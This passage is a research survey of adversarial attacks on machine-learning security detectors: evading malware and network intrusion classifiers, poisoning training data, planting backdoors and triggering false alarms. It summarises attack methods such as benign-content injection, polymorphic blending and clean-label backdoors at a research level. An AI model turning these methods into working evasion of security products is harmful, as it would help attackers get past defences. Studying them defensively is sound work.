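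When attacks do produce files, researchers vary in how well they check that the files still work. The weakest check is to make only changes that should not break the program. A better one is to start the altered program to see whether it runs at all. The best is to run the original and the altered file in a sandbox and compare what they do.

A 2016 attack on PDF malware detectors used this last check. According to Anderson and colleagues, the attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates a set of files and keeps the most promising ones, and compared the behaviour of the resulting files with that of the originals. In about a week, it turned 500 malicious PDFs into nearly 17,000 variants that evaded one detector, including at least one from each original. Pierazzi and colleagues add that the detector had learned to rely on whether a PDF contained font objects, which has nothing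 to do with whether the file is malicious, and that a defender could remove this dependence by ignoring those objects.

### Early attacks on Windows malware detectors

Anderson and colleagues tested how well an attacker could evade a detector by seeing only its verdicts. They used reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent learns from rewards which actions lead to success. The agent edited Windows programs in ways that shouldn't affect how they run, such as renaming a section, adding an unused import, appending bytes or packing the file. It could make up to 20 edits to each file and received a reward whenever the detector judged the altered file benign.

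The target was a decision-tree model trained on 100,000 files. After up to 100,000 practice rounds, the agent, which saw only the model's verdicts, evaded it with 16% of 200 new malicious files. Random edits succeeded with 13%, or about six fewer files. An agent that saw the model's numerical score did slightly worse than the first, at 14%, possibly because it favored small immediate improvements over larger later ones.

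These results are modest, even though the agent described each file using the same features as the target, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. The researchers used real files but had no independent check that the edited malware still worked. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli later warned that this method can break programs, so the attacker has to test them in a sandbox.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, got much better results by choosing more useful content to add. Their attack copies data from benign programs into malware, either at the end of the file or in new sections that the program never uses. It looks for the mixture that minimises

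score of the altered file + λ × number of bytes added

where λ sets how heavily the attack penalises large additions. A genetic algorithm starts with ten random mixtures taken from 75 sections of benign programs. It queries the detector about each one, then combines and randomly changes the best of them, and repeats this until it has used up its allowance of queries.

The researchers attacked two publicly available models: a decision-tree model that used 2,381 features, and MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The decision-tree model normally detected 95% of malware and MalConv detected 69%, both with false positive rates of just under 4%. The table gives their detection rates on 500 malicious files to which the attack had added new sections.

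| Attack setting | Decision trees: detection rate (data added) | MalConv: detection rate (data added) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores visible, 500 queries, heavy size penalty | 57% (356 KB) | 39% (359 KB) |
| Scores visible, 500 queries, almost no size penalty | 14% (1,227 KB) | 4% (935 KB) |
| Only verdicts visible, 30 queries | 31% (1,080 KB) | 4% (880 KB) |

Hiding the scores barely protected the models. The attacker could add a lot of benign content until a file passed, then use the remaining queries to shrink the addition. Adding random bytes had little effect, so the attack depended on the content looking benign. Packing programs with UPX, a common free packer, raised the scores of benign programs, much as the packed section does in the toy model, but on average barely changed the scores of malware.

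A program that has grown by a megabyte of unused data is less plausible as legitimate software, and a security product could use that growth as a feature. The researchers relied on the attack's design to keep the malware working and did not test each file in a sandbox. They acknowledged that the attack is ineffective against a detector that runs the program, because the added data do not change the program's behaviour.

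### The Petya test and the limits of VirusTotal

In their 2022 case study, Demetrio and colleagues used the same method to alter a sample of the Petya ransomware. They optimised the change against the decision-tree model, then uploaded the file to VirusTotal as a transfer attack. The number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40, which they took to illustrate how brittle detectors based on static analysis can be.

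The result concerns a single file, and the count doesn't show why 19 products changed their verdicts. Any change to a file alters its hash and can break a signature, so some products may have missed the altered file without a model misclassifying it. In the larger experiment from 2020, injecting benign content into 200 malicious files reduced the average number of detections from 46.56 to 34.50. Adding 50 KB of random data instead reduced it to 40.80, so almost half of the fall didn't require content that looked benign.

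The products reacted differently. One detected 93.5% of the original files, 85.5% after random data was added and 30.5% after the attack added benign content, which suggests that the benign content deceived a learned model. Another product's detection rate fell from 85% to 46% with random data and to 43.5% with benign content, so it probably failed because it relied on exact matches. The Petya count combines both kinds of failure.

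VirusTotal also tests only part of what a customer buys, because each engine there judges a file in isolation. A full endpoint product can use the file's origin and reputation, monitor the program as it runs, and send it to the cloud for detonation, as Microsoft's did with Bad Rabbit. Anderson and colleagues made this caveat about their own test, in which the median number of detections fell from 31 to 18 out of 63 for 20 altered files. Vendors may also use different settings on VirusTotal from those in their shipped products. A detection or a miss on VirusTotal therefore doesn't guarantee the same result on a customer's computer.

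Finally, the count gives every product equal weight, so it can fall sharply while the most widely used products still detect the file. It also doesn't show how exposed a particular customer is. The altered Petya file still had 40 detections, and Joyce and colleagues required only five, from unrelated products, to label a file malicious. But if a company relied on one of the products that missed the file, that product's file scanner did not protect it.

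### Android apps and recorded behaviour

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their ideas on Android malware. Their target, DREBIN, is a linear classifier much like the toy model. It adds up weights for the permissions, web addresses, components and other elements it finds in an app. They assumed that the attacker knew the model completely. Their software extracted working code from benign apps, along with everything that code depended on, and transplanted it into malicious ones. A condition that was always false prevented the new code from running. Static analysis could not easily establish that the condition was always false, so a product that strips out dead code would probably leave the new code in place.

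The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that DREBIN had detected, except those on which the researchers' code-editing tools failed. It also succeeded every time against Sec-SVM, a version of the model that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had to add more, as in the toy model with smaller string weights, but most transplants took less than 100 seconds. The researchers installed and started the altered apps in an emulator, which confirmed that the apps still ran but didn't test every malicious function.

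Sun and colleagues also attacked Android detectors with rebuilt apps, and reported reducing the detection rates of four machine-learning models by an average of 91.75%. Their altered apps passed an average of 36.69 out of 60 engines on VirusTotal. The same limits apply to interpreting this VirusTotal figure.

Unused code doesn't affect a detector that records what a program does, so the attacker has to add actions that actually run and don't interfere with the attack. *Tarallo* (2025) presents a gradient-guided way to do this against neural networks that read the sequence of system functions a program calls. It ran each original and altered program five times in a sandbox and found that the malware's behaviour was intact in 89% of cases. A program can behave slightly differently each time it runs, which is a good reason to repeat the runs and may explain some of the remaining 11%.

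Working malware can also give behaviour-based models misleading input, but the changes are harder to make. One of the two datasets in the *Tarallo* tests contained malware first seen in 2019, and the sandbox ran Windows 7, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current EDR agent would miss the altered programs. Added calls can also leave evidence. Pierazzi and colleagues observed that an earlier attack of this type inserted calls with no effect, which dynamic analysis could remove, and left traces that simple checks without machine learning could find.

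### Recent tests on Windows malware

The earlier attacks are hard to compare because each study used different models, data and thresholds. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on the same 2017 data and attacked them with altered versions of 5,000 unpacked malicious programs. Some attacks only rewrote an obsolete part of the file header. Others shifted the program's contents to make room for up to 4 KB of new bytes, or injected up to 50 sections from benign programs. Each attack could make up to 500 queries.

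The robustness score summarises, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model detects altered files as the changes get larger. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the model caught 80% of the altered files. F1 combines precision and detection rate on ordinary files, and 1 is a perfect result. The table shows only the six basic models, as the other 24 were variants with added defences.

| Model | Input | F1 on ordinary files | Robustness |
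|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT, decision trees | Features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, neural network | 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv, neural network | 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv, neural network | 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| AvastStyleConv, neural network | 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| ResNet18, neural network | The file converted to a grey image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

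Accuracy on ordinary files is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. MalConv and the decision trees have the same F1 score, but the attacks damaged MalConv far more. Ponte and colleagues concluded that expert-designed features still have an advantage over raw bytes. BBDnn resisted the attacks better than the other neural networks, possibly because it reads so little of each file that it misses much of the injected content. If so, an attacker who placed the content earlier in the file might do better.

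The decision trees scored 0.80 on the benchmark, yet in the 2020 experiment a similar attack reduced detection by such a model to 14%. Much of the difference probably arises because the 14% is the result of the strongest attack on that model, whereas the benchmark's score combines weak and strong attacks and includes files optimised against other detectors. Some injections also added empty sections, because not every benign program had the right kind of data to copy. The benchmark is useful for ranking models, but a score of 0.80 doesn't mean a buyer is protected against a determined attacker.

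In a second recent study, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) compared older and newer targets. They ran five attack tools in six configurations on tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs. For each program they kept one altered version, chosen mainly for its low score from the 2018 EMBER classifier. In one collection, EMBER detected 18,750 of the original files but missed the altered versions of 18,441 of them (98.4%). In another collection, the figure was 92.2%. These percentages are for an attacker who tries several tools and keeps the best result, so a single tool might achieve less.

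EMBER was also weak at detecting these files before they were altered. At the threshold the researchers used, it caught only 42.1% of the unaltered programs in the first collection, compared with 97.6% for the newer EMBER2024 model. Tools aimed directly at EMBER2024 succeeded relatively rarely. Košťál and Jureček concluded that none of the tools they tried could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size.

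Side effects were common in their data. In the first collection, EMBER detected 3,001 malicious programs after alteration that it had originally missed. Almost all came from one tool, which had targeted a different classifier. The researchers did not check whether the altered programs still worked, and they warned that such tools sometimes produce faulty files. Although the files are real, some of the successful evasions may therefore be programs that no longer work.

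Many altered files also got past the weaker commercial engines on VirusTotal, but most of ten leading products resisted the attacks well. Tools optimised for EMBER did especially poorly against the leading products, which suggests that success against an old public model poorly predicts success against a current commercial one.

Košťál and Jureček cite contrary evidence from the developers of MalwareTotal, one of the five tools, who reported evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products. For the new study, the researchers replaced MalwareTotal's commercial packer with a free one and retrained the tool. Packing is among the tool's strongest changes to a file, so the change of packer may explain part of the gap. Both results could be accurate for the products and settings tested, and a vendor would need to run the attacks against its own complete product to know which applies.

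## Deceiving network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector usually works from a summary of traffic. A program called a flow exporter groups the packets that two machines exchange into a flow and records measurements such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, and the protocol and ports used. A machine-learning model then scores these measurements. Some detectors also measure packet content, but encryption now hides most of it from a monitor that lacks the keys.

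Researchers build machine-learning intrusion detectors in two ways. A classifier of known attacks is trained on traffic labelled malicious or benign, much as a malware classifier is trained on labelled files. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and flags anything too different from it. An attacker who wants to evade a classifier has to make the attack look unlike those in the training data, while evading an anomaly detector requires finding out what ordinary traffic looks like on the target network and imitating it.

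### What an attacker can change in traffic

Attackers have less freedom to alter network traffic than to alter malware. Malware can carry a megabyte of data that no program ever reads, but every extra packet goes to a real recipient, takes time to send and may provoke a reply. The packets also have to follow the protocol, or the target will ignore them.

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 13 features of a typical flow-based detector by how much control an outside attacker has over them. The attacker directly controls the duration of the flow and the number of packets and bytes sent. Five more features, the total packets, total bytes and three packet rates, are calculated from other values in the record. The paper treats the remaining five as fixed: the packets and bytes that come back, the protocol and the two port numbers.

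This sorting is useful but approximate. The source port isn't really fixed, because the machine that opens a connection normally chooses it. The number of returning packets isn't fixed either. Under TCP, which carries much internet traffic, the recipient acknowledges the data it receives, so sending more packets usually makes the target send more back.

Features depend on each other. For example, suppose an attacker sends ten packets of 500 bytes, one per second, so nine seconds pass between the first and last. Benign flows on the target network typically contain 15 packets, so the attacker adds five.

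| Feature | Original flow | Five 100-byte packets, same spacing | Five 100-byte packets, same duration | Five 500-byte packets, same spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Bytes sent | 5,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 7,500 |
| Mean packet size | 500 bytes | 367 bytes | 367 bytes | 500 bytes |
| Duration | 9 s | 14 s | 9 s | 14 s |
| Packets per second | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 1.07 |

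An attacker who adds packets to a flow also changes its other features. Suppose the flow has 10 packets, sent one second apart and totaling 5,000 bytes, and the attacker adds five more. Small packets would lower the mean size, while keeping the mean at 500 bytes would require sending 50% more data. Keeping the original spacing would make the flow five seconds longer, while keeping the original duration would raise the packet rate by half. Someone editing the list of features directly could enter 15 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean size of 500 bytes, but no real flow can have those values, because 15 packets with that mean total 7,500 bytes.

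Such changes weaken some attacks more than others. A flood meant to overwhelm a server becomes less effective as it slows down. A program that contacts its operator once an hour loses almost nothing by taking a few seconds longer, so detector designers should expect more disguise in its traffic.

### Blending in with normal traffic

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), showed how an attacker can imitate a network's normal traffic. They targeted PAYL, a research anomaly detector that records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets, with a separate profile for each port and packet length. Web requests consist mostly of printable characters and attack code doesn't, so ordinary attack packets stood out.

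The researchers assumed an attacker who already controlled a machine that communicated with the target, and who knew the detector's algorithm but not its exact threshold. The attacker observes normal packets sent to the target and uses them to build a copy of the detector's profile. The attacker then encodes the attack using only bytes found in normal traffic, and fills the remaining space so that the byte frequencies match too. A short decoding routine restores the original code on the target.

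PAYL learned its profile from 14 days of web traffic, but the attacker's copy of that profile was good enough after 8 to 40 packets. Matching the encoding to normal traffic greatly lowered the attack's scores. An older tool also encoded the attack and padded its packets, but it did not choose the encoded bytes to resemble normal traffic, and none of its attacks scored below 652 with 730-byte packets. When the blended attack was split into five packets of that length, each scored under 64.

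Lowering the threshold barely helped the defender. To stay below the threshold, the attacker needed two 730-byte packets at a false positive rate of 0.01% and five at 10%, a rate no operator could tolerate. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes scored attacks higher, but it also scored normal traffic higher, so it needed a higher threshold and was only slightly better.

In a follow-up paper, *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (2006), Fogla and Lee studied whether software could automatically generate a blended attack for any given detector. Finding the best possible match to normal traffic is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. But they also showed that existing solvers for such problems can find a nearly optimal match, which may be all an attacker needs.

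Blending works when the attacker can reproduce the profile, so Fogla and colleagues suggested making the profile less predictable. PAYL could count pairs of bytes that are a secret, randomly chosen distance apart, or combine several such models with different distances. Early results were promising, but each extra model requires more computation. Fogla and colleagues also expected blended attacks to be caught by detectors that analyse the meaning of the content as well as its statistics, though such analysis is slower.

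#### Learning the profile by experiment

Wenke Lee, a co-author of both papers, described at the National Academies workshop how an attacker who can't observe normal traffic might still infer what the detector accepts. The attacker sends test packets, works out the distribution of accepted traffic from the ones that get through, and then adds noise to the attack until it fits that distribution. Lee also described fooling a worm detector by sending fake traffic alongside the real attack, which corrupted the model's training data.

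Probing works only if the attacker can observe the verdict. A detector that drops suspicious connections reveals its decision each time, but one that only alerts an analyst lets every test packet through, so the attacker learns nothing unless somebody reacts. As with repeated queries to a cloud scanner, a long series of similar attempts from one source can also expose the attacker. Lee argued more broadly that practical constraints may limit what an adversary can do, and that research should account for them.

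### Edited records and altered traffic

Many recent studies edit the feature list directly, which the worked example warned against. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) applied eight standard evasion methods, several first developed for images, to records from NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection that merges several older datasets. The attacks targeted a substitute neural network and then transferred to other models. They succeeded 41% of the time on average. Random forests, for example, detected 97% of the unaltered attacks but only 65% of a test set that mixed unaltered and altered ones.

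Alatawi states that the tests measure sensitivity to changed features and don't establish that anyone could send the corresponding packets. The same caution applies to the proposed defence, which cut the success rate to 3%, because its training data included altered records produced by the same eight methods. If many of those records describe impossible traffic, the defence may partly have learned to recognise traffic that no real attacker could send.

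In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks produce impossible records. They ran seven attack methods on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of network connections, and discarded every result that broke basic rules. For instance, a connection can't use both TCP and UDP, a yes-or-no feature has to be 0 or 1, and the service has to suit the protocol. For the worst method, 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. Methods that change every feature a little, as is common with images, did badly, while one that changes only a few features was the most practical.

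Filtering reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. The paper concludes that restricting attacks to valid inputs often makes them more harmful, but this contradicts most of its results. One attack did become somewhat more severe against one type of model. A record can also pass the filter and still describe traffic that would no longer carry out the attack.

Debicha and colleagues built the constraints into the attack itself. Their method changes only duration, packets sent and bytes sent, and moves each of them towards its average in benign traffic. In round *t*, the new value of feature *f* is

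*x*(*f*) + *c* × *t* × *d* × sign(*M*(*f*) − *x*(*f*))

where *x*(*f*) is the original value, *M*(*f*) is the benign average, *d* is the overall distance between the malicious flow and the average benign flow, and *c* is a small constant. The sign is +1 or −1 and sets the direction of the change. The software then moves any impossible value back into the valid range. It tries all seven combinations of the three features for up to ten rounds, and stops when a substitute model classifies the flow as benign.

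In one study, the defender trained models on half of each of two datasets of traffic from networked devices, and the attacker trained substitute models on the other half. All the defender's models scored above 90% on precision and detection rate before the attacker altered any flows. On the altered flows, average detection rates were between 49% and 64%, depending on the model. One model's detection rate for distributed flooding attacks fell from 100% to 14% on the first dataset and from 96% to 38% on the second. On the second dataset, the average change in flow duration was between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds. A filter trained to recognise altered flows raised the average detection rates only to between 63% and 74% at best.

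These results are more realistic than those from unrestricted edits, but the attack still calculates new values for recorded flows. The detection rates don't show whether the flood or intrusion would have worked after the change.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a more realistic attack in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. Their software changed the timing of packets in recorded attacks and inserted new packets. It then extracted the features from the altered traffic, so they included any side effects of the changes. They reported evasion rates above 97% in half of their test cases against Kitsune, a research anomaly detector. The constraints on traffic rule out many published attacks, but a skilled attacker can still evade at least some detectors within those constraints.

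| Study | Data | What the attacker has | What the attack changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogla and colleagues | Web traffic | The detector's algorithm and samples of normal packets | Packet content | Evasion with five packets even at a 10% false positive rate |
| Grini and colleagues | NSL-KDD | A fully known model, then transfer to others | Any feature, with invalid results discarded | Up to 80.3% of altered records invalid |
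| Alatawi | NF-UQ-NIDS | A substitute model trained on the same data | Any feature | 41% average success |
| Debicha and colleagues | BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT | Half of the same dataset and the same features | Duration, packets and bytes sent | Average detection rates of 49% to 64% |

### Why anomaly detection struggles in operation

Anomaly detectors have problems even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators rarely used learned anomaly detectors although researchers had published so many. They gave five reasons:

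- Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new, which is the task of an anomaly detector.
- Errors are expensive. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and one missed intrusion can do serious damage.
- The detector reports that traffic is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson called this a semantic gap, a different use of the term from the parsing mismatches that deceive the sensing stage.
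- Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network and over short periods, so harmless activity often looks unusual.
- Sound evaluation is difficult because organisations rarely release real traffic, which contains private information.

They considered sophisticated evasion a smaller risk for many sites because it takes effort and expertise, and most attackers at the time looked for any vulnerable machine rather than a particular victim. That argument is weaker for an organisation that attackers have singled out, or once somebody has packaged an evasion method as a tool.

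Sommer's view had changed little by October 2023, when he spoke at a research seminar. He said that AI for finding novel network attacks had been little adopted in practice, according to the seminar's report, *Network Attack Detection and Defense* (Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues). He saw more potential in using AI to help human analysts search for intruders.

An experiment that Max Schrötter and Bettina Schnor presented at the same seminar supports this scepticism. They surveyed 20 papers on learned detectors for networked devices and found comparisons with similar models but not with signature-based detectors. They then rebuilt one of the neural networks. On new traffic that they recorded in the same environment, with the same attacks and tools, its accuracy fell from 99% to 54%. A signature-based detector with a minimal setup outperformed it. They also found no evidence for the claim that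 the model could detect previously unknown attacks. This was a single replication, but accuracy fell even though nobody had changed the traffic to deceive the model.

### How much applies to deployed products

The replication also affects how to interpret the evasion studies. A model that fails on new recordings of familiar attacks has probably learned quirks of its dataset, and an attacker who changes the duration by a second may only be disturbing one of those quirks. A high evasion rate against such a model is weak evidence that attackers could evade a detector that works well on real traffic.

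The datasets are another reason to doubt the results. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset built from simulated traffic recorded in 1998, which Sommer and Paxson already considered too old in 2010. The two datasets that Debicha and colleagues used are newer and include attacks on networked devices, but they come from a university test network. Real networks have more varied benign traffic, which could force an operator to set a higher threshold and so make evasion easier. The datasets could therefore make evasion look either easier or harder than it is on a real network.

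Researchers also tend to overstate what attackers can do. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) proposed describing an attacker by five kinds of power: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, the ability to observe its outputs, and the ability to alter real traffic rather than only the numbers derived from it. They argued that much of the literature assumes attackers who know everything about the detector or can query it freely, while in practice the detector sits inside a network the attackers have not yet entered.

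The black-box attacker in Debicha and colleagues' tests knows more than the label suggests. The paper describes an outsider who builds an imitation of the target's network from public information, but in the experiment the attacker's data came from the same test network as the defender's, and the two sides' models performed almost identically on unaltered traffic. It is more plausible that an outsider could guess the detector's features, because common flow exporters all record duration, packet counts and byte counts.

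The detectors in these evasion studies were all research models, so the attacks' success rates are not estimates for commercial products, which may also use signatures, reputation lists and data from endpoints. But any detector that relies heavily on the duration, timing or size of what the attacker sends has the same weakness, because the attacker can choose those values. The target's replies are harder for the attacker to control, so an unusual volume of data leaving a server deserves more weight than normal-looking packet timing.

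A buyer can test a product more directly by running known attacks against a test machine on their own network, first unchanged and then with altered timing and padding. The test should use the threshold the product will use in operation and record the alerts and whether each attack still worked.

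## Corrupting training data and provoking false alarms

Vendors keep retraining their detectors, partly on data from outsiders. An attacker who supplies some of that data can change the detector itself, which evasion does not do. The attacker may want the detector to become less accurate in general, miss chosen malware, or flag harmless files.

### Where attackers can write to the data

Security companies train malware classifiers on tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020). Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes programs written for a single company and many versions of popular ones. These companies therefore take files from shared services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload. They also collect telemetry from customers' computers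 and look at each other's verdicts.

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reported that Microsoft was receiving thousands of specially crafted files and suspect telemetry every month. Attackers were looking for weak points in Microsoft's signatures, corrupting its data and exploiting the way vendors share samples.

Uploaders don't normally control the labels, but a false label can spread from one antivirus engine to others. Krebs on Security (2015) describes a 2010 experiment in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, other vendors' products had flagged all ten as dangerous. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors* reports 20 files and says that 14 other engines copied the verdict. A file's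 many detections may therefore all come from one product's verdict. The rule that Joyce and colleagues used, which requires five unrelated products to flag a file, works only if the researcher knows which products copy from which.

### Misleading a worm detector

Some of the earliest experiments targeted Polygraph, a research system that wrote signatures for worms automatically. A worm spreads by itself from machine to machine, and a polymorphic worm scrambles its code in every copy, except for a few bytes that the exploit needs to work. Polygraph searched for those bytes in a pool of suspicious traffic, which could come from decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to contact.

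*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a simulated worm that sent a fake flow alongside each real one. The fake looked like the worm but lacked the bytes that the exploit needed. The signature generator Polygraph grouped similar flows to find what they had in common, but each worm copy had more in common with its own fake than with other copies. As a result, the signatures often matched nothing the worm would send next. Wenke Lee, one of the researchers, later recalled this trick at the National Academies workshop.

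Polygraph also generated signatures that added up scores for strings typical of suspicious traffic. The fakes included fragments of ordinary web requests to make legitimate traffic score highly too. In one test, the highest threshold that caught any copies of the worm also flagged 11.74% of normal requests.

Polygraph's developers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was unrelated traffic. With one fake for each worm copy, so that fakes made up 50% of the pool, all signature types failed together in 44.4% of runs in one group of tests and 20% in another. With two fakes per copy, the figures were 62.2% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues wrote that 50% noise could defeat the system most of the time, which is true of most signature types individually but not of all of them together. They tested their own reimplementation because Polygraph's software was not public.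 Even so, the gap between 80% and 50% is a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness based on random errors.

Better labelling would remove the fakes, since they never infect anything. But Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, showed that an attacker can mislead the learner even when every label is correct. Suppose a worm can carry α pieces of unnecessary content, and each copy includes each piece with probability *p*. After the learner has seen *s* copies, about

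*n* = α × *p*ˢ

pieces will have appeared in all of them by chance, and the signature will require them. A new copy contains all *n* pieces with probability *p*ⁿ, so the signature misses a share of 1 − *p*ⁿ. With 400 pieces and *p* = 0.995, that is about 85% of new copies after 10 samples, 52% after 200 and 1% after 1,000. The learner gets there in the end, but the worm spreads in the meantime.

Newsome and colleagues modelled that delay for a million vulnerable machines and a learner watching 1,000 addresses. The worm infected 4,990 machines before Polygraph had a correct signature when it carried no extra content, and 330,000 when it carried extra content and dropped one piece of it each time a new signature appeared. The model assumed that new signatures reached every machine instantly, so a real defender might do worse.

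### Lowering a malware classifier's accuracy

Kozák and Jureček (2025) asked in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* whether altered malware or altered benign software does more damage as training data. They reversed seven tools that disguise malware, in eight configurations, so that the tools edited benign Windows programs until a classifier flagged the programs as malware. One tool was the genetic algorithm that Demetrio and colleagues had used to add benign content to malware, and the reversed version added malicious content to benign programs. Depending on the configuration, the reversed tools made their target classifier flag 16% to 98% of the benign files, while the original versions got 36% to 93% of the malicious files past it.

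The researchers then used the altered files to poison the 30,000-file training set of a decision-tree classifier. At a contamination rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier detected 83.88% of malware when the altered files were benign and 86.07% when they were malware. At false positive rates of 2% to 5%, the gap was about 1 to 1.4 percentage points.

The evidence is weak for Kozák and Jureček's conclusion that benign examples are the more effective poison. They tested each configuration separately, with only 2,000 training files. The clean classifier detected 62.44% of malware, and the poisoned ones detected between 59.58% and 63.84%, so a few did slightly better than the clean one. In five of the eight configurations, altered malware did more damage than altered benign files. The damage may have been so small because the poison replaced genuine files of the same class,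 so its labels were apparently correct. Vendors deliberately add correctly labelled altered files when they train a model to resist evasion.

### Hidden triggers in malware classifiers

A backdoor is harder to notice than a general loss of accuracy. Severi and colleagues built a clean-label backdoor by adding a trigger to benign files in the training set, so that the classifier would pass malware with the same trigger. Their trigger was a particular combination of feature values.

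The researchers chose the trigger with SHAP, the method that Sun and colleagues used to study evasion. Their most effective triggers set important features to values that gave the model little evidence either way, so a modest number of poisoned files could determine how the model classified files with those values. A stealthier version combined values that already occurred together in many benign files.

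The main target was a decision-tree classifier trained on 600,000 Windows programs with 2,351 features each. The table gives the share of malware carrying the trigger that the classifier still detected, counting only files that a classifier trained on clean data had caught without the trigger.

| What the attacker has | Poisoned share of training set | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
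| Full knowledge, free choice of features | 0.25% | Under 50% |
| Full knowledge, free choice of features | 1% | Under 3% |
| Queries to the model, 17 editable features | 1% | 44.62% |
| A substitute model, a fifth of the data, 17 editable features, stealthy trigger | 1% | About 89% |
| The same | 4% | About 60% |

The result of under 3% required changing only eight features, but the changes were made to feature values, not to real programs. When Severi and colleagues wrote software to insert triggers into real programs, they could reliably control just 17 features. They ran 100 benign and 100 malicious programs through a sandbox to check the results. Every benign program that accepted the trigger kept its benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still worked as malware. An attacker can discard the ones that fail, so the failures mainly limit which malware can be used rather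 than prevent the attack.

When the attacker had full control of the features, the attack changed the false positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary files by a similar amount. A vendor that tests a new model only on clean files would therefore probably release it.

The best reason to doubt that this attack would work on a commercial classifier is the number of files it might need. One per cent of this training set is 6,000 files, but in a collection of 100 million it would be a million. Batchelder and Jia counted thousands of crafted files per month, and the experiments didn't test whether a smaller share would work in a larger collection. The attacker also has to know which features the vendor measures. An unnoticed backdoor in a commercial classifier is plausible, but the laboratory success rates don't show how likely it is.

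### False alarms as a weapon

An attacker can also harm a company by making its security product block something the company needs. The product already has permission to delete files and cut connections, so the attacker doesn't have to break in. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, named this attack after an immune system that reacts to harmless substances. The attacker sends traffic that causes a signature generator to produce signatures matching legitimate requests. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could choose which type of request the filter would block.

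Microsoft's antivirus team described such an attack on its own product in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder). According to Jia and Batchelder, somebody poisoned Microsoft's automated systems with hundreds of crafted files on 6 March 2013. The next day, the systems issued three false detections. One labelled an installer for a Brother printer as a trojan, and the others flagged an Epson service and a small file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct them.

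Hundreds of files are far fewer than the 6,000 in the backdoor experiment. Automated systems can write a new signature from a handful of examples, whereas a handful has little effect on a classifier, which averages over its whole training set. A signature can also do damage by matching files other than those that prompted it. Blocking an attacker's altered copy of a printer installer does little harm because hardly anyone has that copy, but a loosely written signature may match the original too.

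It is unclear who carries out these attacks. According to a 2015 Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to induce false alarms in their products. In the same story, two former Kaspersky employees alleged that their company had done this to its rivals. Kaspersky denied it. According to DV Hardware, the company said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when a third party got its product to flag files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam.

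False alarms also help an attacker who wants to get malware through. An administrator whose product has just disabled the office printers may add exemptions, raise the blocking threshold or switch the product off. Against network detectors, an attacker can use a cruder method and send harmless packets that match known signatures until analysts can't keep up with the alerts. Vendors already accept some missed malware to avoid false alarms, as Microsoft did with the threshold that let Bad Rabbit run. An attacker who can make false alarms more common pushes vendors and customers to accept more missed malware.

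### What the countermeasures cost

Defences against poisoning all make a detector slower to learn about new threats or leave it with less data to learn from. The results above don't directly measure these effects in a working product, so a vendor has to estimate them.

Vendors can start by recording where each label came from, so that they can count copies of a verdict only once and withdraw every label from a source that turns out to be corrupt. DV Hardware's account of the Kaspersky story reported that security companies had already become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict. Closely monitoring a real server can provide stronger evidence than a verdict because, as Newsome and colleagues noted, it can show whether incoming traffic actually takes control of a program. This would exclude Perdisci's fake flows, but the monitoring slows the server significantly and so yields fewer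 labels. It also doesn't protect against poisoned files whose labels are correct.

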